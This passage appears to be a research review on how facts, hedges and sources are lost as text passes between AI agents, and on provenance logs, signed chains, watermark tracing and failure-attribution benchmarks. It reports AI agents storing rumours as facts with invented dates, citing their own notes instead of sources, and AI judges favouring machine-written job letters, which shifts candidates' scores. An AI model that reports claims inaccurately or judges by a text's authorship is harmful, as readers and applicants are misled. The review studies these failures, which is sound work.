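Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, looked at which parts of a text survive as AI agents pass it on. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it. A Gemini 3.0 Flash agent then passed the important parts to another, which did the same, for 100 steps. They repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

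Few real pipelines have 100 steps, so the speed of the early losses matters more than the final count. The agents always kept the city's name and usually kept the project's cost. Hedged statements such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step, meaning half were lost after a single handover. Quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps. The agents therefore kept the story's subject but dropped much of what a reader would need to judge it. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader restored almost nothing.

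Agents can make tentative text sound more certain and overconfident text sound less certain. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten had moved to about 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. Both changes make it harder to judge how good the evidence is, because a rumour and a well-established result end up sounding alike.

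Other evidence on hedging is consistent with this but weaker. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges without a matching rise in formal ones. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived. This is a correlation, and academic writing may have changed for other reasons.

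### Merging, memory, translation and plain text

Source information is less likely to be lost when an agent summarises a single document, because the software already has a record of which document it used. Merging several documents is harder because the agent has to work out which sources support each part of a new sentence and cite them all.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced these errors in three open-source systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They checked sampled sentences from each agent against that agent's own input, so that mistakes inherited from earlier agents weren't counted against it. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes. Agents that summarised one document made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In the third system, AI-Q, an agent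 that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. The systems used different models, so summarising the results together may not explain the whole gap.

In AI-Q, the lead agent that wrote the final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them, and most of those were citation errors. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the identifiers of an agent's notes instead of the source documents, so a reader who followed the citation would find more machine-written text.

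Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes in AI-Q. The first gave the lead agent extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes, and the second was an instruction not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims with adequate citations from about 64.5% to nearly 70%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be quite small. But the first fix also leaves the source's own words available for checking.

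Memory adds a further problem, because a stored note can outlast the conversation it came from. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0, a widely available memory system for agents. One input was "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg." The system stored this as a fact, with no mention of rumour, and added that Alice's promotion had happened around late July or early August, a date with no basis in the input.

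Kwon's checking program flagged five of the eight notes that mem0 made from hearsay. That count is only a rough indication, because about a quarter of the program's flags on real notes are false alarms and it also misses cases. The problem also depends on the material. A lost qualifier, such as a hedge or source, explained 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations that Kwon had designed in earlier work to contain hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from business emails, where most bad notes contained invented or wrongly inferred claims. Kwon labelled the notes alone, and on a second pass gave the same label only 70% of the time.

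Repeated rewriting can make an agent's memory less useful as well as less traceable. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed agents that kept condensing their records of past tasks. The memories helped at first, but performance later declined, in some cases below that of agents with no memory. According to Hu, in *Silence Is Endorsement*, summaries and stored notes can also leave out the fact that nobody has verified a claimed approval, which makes automated checks less reliable.

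Translation can change the facts in a text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load wrote off a £50,000 car. In the version produced after ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. Current models translate much better, but even a perfect translation makes a source harder to trace, because searching for the translated wording won't find the original.

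Converting a document to plain text removes links and can remove footnotes and table headings, even if the prose stays the same. If a web page links the words "a recent survey" to the survey, the plain text keeps those words but not the address. Similar information is lost when software flattens a structured tool result for a model's context window.

### One passage, two steps

In the home-heating example, suppose that the research agent finds a second estimate and writes these notes:

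> The trade association estimates that heat-pump sales grew about 12% last year, based on a survey of 400 installers [1]. A wholesaler thinks growth was probably closer to 7% [2].

The summary agent merges the two sources:

> Heat-pump sales grew about 12% last year, although one estimate is lower [1].

The software then saves a shorter version to memory as plain text:

> Heat-pump sales rose 12% last year.

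| Information | Research notes | After merging | After saving to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 12% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Figure is approximate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Survey of 400 installers | Yes | Only through the citation | No |
| Wholesaler's 7% | Yes | Only that a lower estimate exists | No |
| Citations | Both | One | None |

After the merge, a careful reader can still follow the citation to the survey, but the wholesaler's estimate has lost its source. After the second step, no citation remains, so an agent that reads the note a month later would have to search for the figure again and might not find the same page.

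Neither step added a false statement, which makes the loss hard to catch. A checker that tests only whether the previous version supports the new one could approve both steps. Kwon asked two Claude models whether stored notes would mislead a later reader. Of 20 notes that Kwon had judged misleading, Haiku 4.5 caught 6 and Sonnet 5 caught 10. When the models passed the others, they often explained that the main fact was still there. A different prompt might work better, but a checker needs to compare the hedges and sources as well as the claim.

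### When a summary comes back as a source

Losing a source does more damage when the resulting text becomes a source itself. Suppose the company saves its finished report in a collection that its agents can search:

1. Software splits the report into passages and adds them to the search index, which already contains the trade association's page.
2. Another agent later searches for heat-pump sales and retrieves both the page and the report.
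3. The report doesn't name its source, so the agent writes that two sources agree on 12%.
4. The company saves that text too. The index now has three documents that depend on one survey.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how machine-written text affects a search collection. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each. A small model then combined the pages into new articles, and they added 20 of these per question, one at a time. They compared a standard keyword ranking with a ranking by a language model:

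| Machine-written share of the collection | Share of top ten, keyword ranking | Share of top ten, model ranking | Correct answers, keyword ranking | Correct answers, model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Machine-written articles were overrepresented in the top results, but the accuracy of the answers barely changed, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed. The articles were also correct more often than the web pages (66.8% versus 51.7%), so replacing the pages wasn't obviously bad for users in the short run.

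The 20 articles contained no new evidence. If one of the original pages had a mistake and its publisher corrected it, the copies would still contain the mistake and outnumber the correction. The test probably exaggerates how far ordinary machine-written text would dominate, because Yu and colleagues told the model to write like a search-optimisation specialist and gave it keywords from the original pages.

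Druck and Smith studied a narrower loop, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. Software removed the citations from each answer before turning it into an article. A single such article made the answers noticeably more alike. The simulations ran for up to 30 rounds, and 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations ended with essentially the same answer every time. In the most realistic version, where the new articles competed with the original pages in a search, the rate was still about 74% for comparison questions and 83% for more general ones in the larger runs. Without these articles, the answers did not converge in this way.

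Early in one set of simulations, the model cited 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers, 9.4% of the other machine-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones, so machine authorship alone doesn't explain which pages it cited. Its own articles were often clearer and more direct, but among the pages rated highest for those qualities, it still cited 38.2% of its own and 13.3% of the rest. To identify the pages with the most influence, the search tool would therefore need to know which model wrote each page, not just that it was AI-generated.

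Even that wouldn't cover every case. Druck and Smith point out that a person might ask a chatbot for the best films ever made and then write an article around its list. Although a person would have written the article, it would still feed the chatbot's answer back to the chatbot, and only a record of lineage would reveal the connection.

These simulations don't show how far the loop has progressed on the real web. Nobody published new independent pages while they ran, and commercial search tools may already filter out near-duplicates. Yu and colleagues suggest checking provenance before a document enters the index. For a company's own reports, this could be fairly simple, since the software that runs the agents can log which pages they opened. If the heating report kept a link to the trade association's page, a search tool could group the report with that page and count them as one source.

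## Reconstructing which agent wrote what

Suppose a customer complains that the heating report says heat-pump sales rose by 12%, when they rose by 7%, and the company wants to know which of its agents put in the wrong figure. It can check a log of the run or a chain of signed records, if it kept either. If it has only the published text, it has to look for evidence in the wording.

### Execution logs and provenance graphs

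An execution log lists events in the order they happened, but one step can follow another without being related to it. A provenance graph adds the connections. In the version Wang and colleagues define in their survey, the nodes are pieces of content, such as a message or a stored note, and events, such as a search or a model call, much like PROV's entities and activities. A log entry that covers both a search and its results becomes two linked nodes.

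The graph has nine types of link, and the evidence needed to establish them differs:

| Type of link | What it records | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | Which event read or produced which content, and which version replaced another | Mostly from the log |
| Derive | Which content is a reworked version of earlier content | By checking whether one was made from the other |
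| Trigger, depend on | What changed an agent's behaviour | Usually by rerunning the step with something changed |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | Whether one piece of content backs up, conflicts with or cancels another | By reading both |

More detailed logging therefore can't fill in the whole graph. To find out which of the ten pages the research agent opened supplied the 12%, an engineer could rerun the step ten times, leaving out a different page each time, and see when the 12% disappears. This can fail if two pages contain the same figure, and each test needs several repeats because a model's output varies from run to run.

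Asking the agent for its sources is easier, but its answers are unreliable. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers who need an auditable agent log each step, then spend their money on making runs replayable and on a consistent procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Logging every token would cost more without providing either of these.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) turns W3C's PROV standard into a working system for scientific computing. Its graph records each model call with its prompt and response, and the model's name, provider and settings. It attributes the response to an agent and links the call to the tool that made it. The graph also records ordinary computing tasks, so a scientist can trace an agent's decision back through a simulation to a sensor reading. A developer only has to add a line above each tool's code and wrap the model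 in a recorder.

The intended use is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model explores the possible settings, software scores them, and GPT-4o picks one. That choice also informs the next layer's decision, so a mistake at layer 2 can affect everything printed on top of it. With the graph, a scientist can trace a faulty decision back to the prompt and response behind it, then forward to the affected layers.

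This is a demonstration, not strong evidence that the system works well in practice. Souza and colleagues ran example queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's and didn't measure accuracy or cost. Their software also stores only an ID and a name for each agent, so it wouldn't show which version was running.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few systems both kept detailed records and used them for several purposes. Systems that check claims against sources mostly covered retrieved documents and ignored tools and memory. Systems that follow untrusted data into tool calls often didn't check whether the evidence supported a claim. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tested a complete provenance chain. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed some systems.

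For the heating company's own debugging, an ordinary log is probably enough, but a customer or a court may want protection against later edits.

### A signed chain over three handovers

Techniques for protecting a log have existed for decades. Chang and Echizen (2025), in *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance*, mention signatures, timestamps and audit trails as common ways to secure metadata. A signed chain combines them in a simple way. After each step, the software around an agent writes a record like this one:

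```json
{
  "agent": "summary-agent",
  "inputs_hash": "91ab",
  "output_hash": "3e78",
  "previous_record_hash": "d05f",
  "signature": "signed with the summary agent's private key"
}
```

The hashes here are invented and shortened. The signature covers the other four fields. In the heating example, the research agent hands its finding to the summary agent, which hands its summary to the report agent, which hands the report to the editor:

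| Agent that signs | Hash of inputs | Hash of output | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | `7c2e` (association's page) | `91ab` (finding) | None | `d05f` |
| Summary agent | `91ab` (finding) | `3e78` (summary) | `d05f` | `6b14` |
| Report agent | `3e78` (summary) | `c9d2` (report) | `6b14` | `e837` |

To check the chain, an auditor verifies the three signatures and confirms that each record contains the hash of the one before it and that each agent's input matches the previous agent's output. She also hashes the report she received and compares the result with `c9d2`.

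Suppose someone at the company wants to blame the research agent and changes "12%" to "21%" in the stored finding. The finding no longer matches its hash, `91ab`. If they also change the hash in the research agent's record, the record's signature fails. If they have that agent's key and sign the record again, the record's own hash changes, and the summary agent's record no longer points to it. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite and re-sign all three records.

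That protection works well when three companies each hold one key. If the heating company holds all of them, it can produce a new chain that passes every check. To prevent this, it could send the last hash, `e837`, to the customer or an independent timestamping service as soon as the run ends. A chain that had been rewritten or had its last records cut off would end in a different hash.

If the keys were secure and an outsider has the final hash, the chain proves that each key holder committed to a particular output and a particular set of inputs, and that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records since. It leaves several things unproven:

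- The agent may not have written the output, since whoever controls the key can sign any text.
- The output may not depend on the listed inputs. The software could also have left an input out.
- The content may be wrong. The summary agent's record is valid even though its summary leaves out the survey of 400 installers.

The chain contains only hashes, and nobody can turn a hash back into text. An auditor who wants to find the missing survey also needs the stored finding, which she can check against the chain to confirm that it is the original. Hashes don't fully protect confidential messages, though. An outsider who suspects that a message reads "sales rose" followed by a percentage can hash every likely version until one matches. Adding a long random number to each text before hashing it prevents this.

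Exact matching is also a weakness once the report is published. An editor who corrects a comma has to add her own record, and a reader who has only a copied paragraph can't check it against the chain.

### Naming the agent that caused a failure

A complete record shows who wrote each message, but someone still has to decide which message caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models can do this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of them, each for a single task. The other system is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, which supplied 58 of the failures. The tasks are real-world questions, many requiring web searches.

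For each run, a model must name the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. When several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. If a research agent misread a page and a summary agent repeated the mistake, correcting either message would have fixed the report, so the benchmark's correct answer is the research agent, whose error came first.

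Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find a mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through the steps one by one until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. The table also includes two results from October 2026. The GPT-4o rows are for tests in which the model wasn't given the right answer to the original question.

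| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, all at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
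| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

On the generated systems, all three original methods were worse than chance at finding the step. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o name the agent but not the step, probably because one detail is hard to pick out in a long text.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, which has a model turn the log into a graph of which steps used information from which others, then trace back from the wrong answer. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. This produces up to four suspects, and the model judges, without rerunning anything, whether fixing each one would have saved the run. EMFA improves greatly on plain GPT-4o, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out the lineage.

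The Opus 5 figures are from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They show that newer models have improved a lot without any special method. The percentages imply that the study tested only about 63 generated runs and 28 from Magentic-One, so each Magentic-One run changes the score by 3.6 points. Opus 5 found the step in 35.7% of the Magentic-One runs and the older Opus 4.8 in 39.3%, a difference of one run.

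Part of the remaining error comes from incomplete logs. Who&When mostly records what agents wrote and leaves out what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs, settings and tool records. With all of this available, their main method found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and settings, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy to 33%. A company that stores only its agents' messages therefore lacks much of the information it would need to trace a failure.

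People also disagree about what responsibility means. Chen and colleagues blame a checking agent that missed an earlier mistake it was supposed to catch, whereas Who&When would normally attribute the failure to the agent that made the mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects judgments from several experts for each failure and doesn't assume a single right answer. That seems sensible for the heating report, where the summary agent dropped the source, the report agent didn't ask for it and the editor didn't notice.

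High scores can also reflect the way a benchmark was made. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor. If decisive errors tend to come early, a program can do well by always guessing an early step. This may affect another result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small model. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of generated runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt to the same model. They conclude that the model has information it doesn't express, but the classifier may also have learned where the labelled errors usually are.

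A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the guesswork about what caused a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a classifier that reads one message at a time, using a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors. The classifier matched GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on the inserted errors, which made up for doing worse on the natural ones.

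### Implicit Execution Tracing

All of these methods need a log. But in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who has only the text, with no names and no marks where one agent stops and another starts. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), gives each agent its own watermark key. A trusted auditor keeps a registry of which key belongs to which agent.

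While an agent writes, the software changes the model's word choices slightly:

1. It uses the agent's key and the preceding text to shuffle the vocabulary into a new order.
2. It applies a fixed pattern of small bonuses and penalties to the shuffled words, based on the key.
3. It puts the words back in their original order, and the model picks the next one using the adjusted scores.

The auditor later repeats the shuffle for every token in the text and every key in the registry. A token scores above zero for a key if that key's pattern favoured it. Scores average above zero for the key of the agent that wrote the passage and roughly zero for every other key. Scores for single tokens are too noisy to use, so the auditor's software averages them over a 64-token window, which it moves along the text 16 tokens at a time.

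Suppose the company publishes a page that starts with the summary agent's text and continues with the report agent's. The window scores might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Window | Summary agent's key | Report agent's key | Leader's margin | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
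| 5 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. It shrinks in windows 3 and 4 because they contain text from both agents. To locate the change, the software subtracts the average margin, 0.22, from each margin and keeps a running total of the differences. The total is furthest from zero at window 4. If that distance exceeds a set threshold, the software puts a boundary there, then searches the rest of the text for more boundaries. It then assigns each segment to the agent with the strongest signal, which here means assigning windows 1 to 3 to the summary agent and the rest to the report agent.

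Nian and colleagues tested IET on conversations between four, five or six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. They measured the share of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent, and how closely the recovered handovers matched the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Token accuracy | Handover similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek V3.1, prompted | 0.19–0.32 | – |
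| Statistical comparison with a prototype of each agent | 0.73–0.77 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Ordinary watermarks, one key per agent | 0.74–0.84 | 0.33–0.62 |
| IET | 0.82–0.87 | 0.91–0.95 |

The prompted models did little better than guessing, which would be right about 25% of the time with four agents and 17% with six. The task was hard because every agent ran on the same Llama model and so probably wrote in much the same style. Ordinary watermarks are a more informative comparison. Giving each agent its own watermark key already achieves most of IET's token accuracy, and IET adds between two and seven percentage points. IET has a larger advantage in recovering which agent handed over to which.

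When Nian and colleagues expanded the registry from 4 keys to 12, accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.863 to 0.860. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders also made little difference in most tests. The watermark had no statistically significant effect on the model's performance in arithmetic or school maths, but each test had only 100 problems, so a small effect would be easy to miss.

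### Does tracing help find the failure?

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and measured how often a model could still identify the responsible agent:

| Way of reading the log | Names present | Names removed | Names removed, then recovered with IET |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

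The drop from 54% to 4% is mostly a result of how the test works. Removing the names meant calling every agent "Agent", so a model that spotted the right message still couldn't give the right name.

The comparison may also mix two models. The scores with names present are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-4o, but Nian and colleagues say they used a much smaller Llama model. IET's own score with names present, 54.2%, is a safer baseline, and the method kept a little under half of that accuracy.

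The recovered 24% is useful only if the auditor couldn't do as well by guessing. Zhang and colleagues put random choice at 29.1% for the generated systems, which Nian and colleagues mainly used. An auditor with a registry of the agents could make that guess. When the models read the whole log, tracing raised their accuracy at finding the step only from 9.7% to 10.7%. The experiments therefore support IET as a way to tell which agent wrote which passage, but they don't yet show that it helps much with finding the cause of a failure.

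IET's design has three limits. Every agent has to use its key, so IET can't attribute text from an outside agent that has no key. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal. Nian and colleagues also don't try to address forgery.

Moderate changes to the text reduced accuracy less than the earlier results on watermarks might suggest. Token accuracy fell by 2.4% after translation into French and back, by 5.3% after translation through Chinese, and by 5.6% when a tenth of the segments were replaced with unmarked text. But these tests gave the software the boundaries of each agent's text and only four agents to choose from. An auditor who has to find the boundaries in rewritten text would probably do worse.

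### Chronicles that survive a rewrite

IET can't reconstruct the history of the heating report itself, because each full rewrite leaves only the latest agent's signal. Chang and Echizen designed their method for this situation. Each agent's text contains a watermark that stands for the whole sequence of agents so far, which they call a chronicle.

If the research, summary and report agents are numbers 1, 2 and 3, and 0 means an empty place, the chronicle develops like this:

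1. The research agent writes its finding with the watermark for [1, 0, 0].
2. The system reads that chronicle from the finding, adds the summary agent, and has it write with the watermark for [1, 2, 0].
3. The system reads the chronicle from the summary, adds the report agent, and has it write with the watermark for [1, 2, 3].

Every possible chronicle has its own fixed green list, and the system identifies a text's chronicle by finding the list with the most matches in the text. From the final report, the system would then identify all three agents in order, even if the report kept none of the research agent's words.

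Chang and Echizen tested this with two to four agents over three to six steps. They started from the last paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and had randomly chosen agents continue it, each seeing only the text from the step before. With a weak watermark, accuracy fell as the sequence got longer, because a misread chronicle carries over to the next step. With a stronger watermark, accuracy was nearly perfect, but the model's word choices became less natural. All the agents ran on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards.

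The method becomes impractical for large pipelines because the system has to compare the text with every possible chronicle. Four agents and six steps give 5⁶ (15,625) possibilities. Ten agents and twenty steps give about 7 × 10²⁰.

The chronicle also survives only as long as every agent takes part. An outside model that rewrites the report could erase the whole history. Chang and Echizen didn't test that or any deliberate attack. They compare chronicles to signed and timestamped records, but the agents have no private keys, so anyone with the word lists could write a text whose chronicle names the wrong agents.

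### Choosing a method before the run

None of these records can be created after the complaint arrives. For the heating company, a log with full inputs would be the most useful, because only that log can lead directly back to the survey of 400 installers. Signing the log is worth the extra work if the agents belong to different companies or outsiders need to rely on it. Signals in the text are a fallback for text that has been separated from its records, and they identify agents, not sources.

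| Method | What it needs | What it survives | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log and provenance graph | Recording software, storage and access to the log | Any rewriting of the text, since the log is separate; not the loss of the log | Inputs, outputs and order of steps; causes only with reruns |
| Signed chain of records | A key for each agent, the stored texts and an outside copy of the last hash | Transfer between companies; exposes tampering, but any edit to the text breaks the match | Which key holder committed to which inputs and output |
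| Implicit Execution Tracing | A key for each cooperating agent and a registry | Loss of names and boundaries, cuts and light rewriting; not heavy rewriting | Which agent wrote each passage of the final text |
| Chronicle | Shared word lists and the cooperation of every agent | Full rewrites by participating agents; untested against outside rewriting | The order in which agents contributed, but not what each one wrote |

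## What reviewers misjudge when the author is unknown

People and AI systems that review a pipeline's output rarely have an execution log or a watermark key, so they usually rely on the text alone. They often count copies of one claim as separate confirmations and give texts credit for their style. Knowing who wrote a text helps with the first mistake, but it can introduce new biases into judgements of quality.

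### Five reports that count as one

Suppose the editor of the heating report doubts the 12% figure and finds five other reports that agree with it. If the same model wrote all five, or they all rely on the trade association's survey, they provide much less support than five independent reports would. *The Invisible Handshake*, a May 2026 essay from United Nations University, calls this an "illusion of independent validation". It can arise innocently, when someone asks a second chatbot for its opinion on the first one's answer and it builds on the same assumptions.

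To see how large the illusion can be, suppose n sources each estimate sales growth with error variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two sources' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always err together.

1. The variance of the average estimate is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the result is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.
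2. The average of k independent sources would have a variance of σ²/k.
3. The two are equal when k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This k is the effective number of independent sources. For five reports with ρ = 0.8, it is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. More reports would barely raise k, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.25. The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. A low k does not show that the figure is wrong, since one good survey may be enough.

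### How often models make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven model families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation where the models' errors were independent, the vote was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

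*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar correlation among 21 judges that checked product data, some of which were the same model with different instructions. The panel still outperformed each of its members. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured a much higher correlation among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when they forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions.

| Study | Judges or forecasters | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
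|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last effective number comes from putting Spiro's correlation into the formula. That correlation partly reflects how unpredictable the events were. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if they had nothing in common.

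Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, because they show whether two models pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

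Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which raises these figures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this across 38 models and ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing differed most. These numbers are less reassuring than they look because the correction used the other models' mistakes to estimate chance. It therefore removes much of the effect of any misconception that most models share, which is the kind that would mislead the editor.

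Knowing which models wrote the five reports would help her a little. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those rates, five reports from one family would count as 1.6 sources, and five from different families as 2.1. Knowing where the reports got the 12% could help much more. If they all took it from one survey, they count as one source for that figure, however many models handled it. If each relied on its own survey, they could be nearly independent even if one model wrote them all, as long as it copied the numbers correctly.

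Correlated errors also weaken automated review. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. If the company's checking agent runs on the same model as its report agent, the checking agent's approval is weaker evidence that a report is correct than it seems.

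### AI judges' taste for machine-written text

Developers often use a model to score texts or choose between them. Early research on bias in these judgements focused on models that favour their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recounts that in 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked this self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own text.

Some of the early evidence has since weakened. A judge that can't answer a question may well choose a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, accounted for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

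There is stronger evidence that models prefer machine-written text in general. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues had five models describe products, research papers and films, and had the same models choose between those descriptions and human ones. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin reanalysed the results and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. There was probably enough data to detect a self-preference of five points, but not one of two points.

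*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between people and a model. People rated human and machine stories much the same on most criteria, but the model gave every machine-written story a perfect score for originality and other criteria. Neither the people nor the model was told who had written the stories.

Self-preference may be stronger when a model reads text for facts. Żatuchin also reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions from two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The models noticeably favoured passages they had written, and favoured those from a model in the same family almost as much. A model's own passage repeats claims the model would make anyway, so the models could be favouring text that agrees with them rather than text they wrote. Either preference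 would make an old mistake harder to correct in a pipeline.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested how such preferences affect applicants in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letters, those by the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above average and those by the least favoured scored 0.53 below. When the judges also saw the CVs, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. The judges' preference for their own letters then stood out more, ranging from about zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

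In the worst pairing of writing models, about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates for a job lost out to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letter. Pagan and colleagues traced the judge's preferences mostly to measurable features of the letters, such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement. Giving the judge more evidence about the candidate reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

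### Whether a truthful label helps an AI judge

One possible remedy is to tell the judge who wrote each text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* with ten current models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove differences in style, the researchers had each model choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

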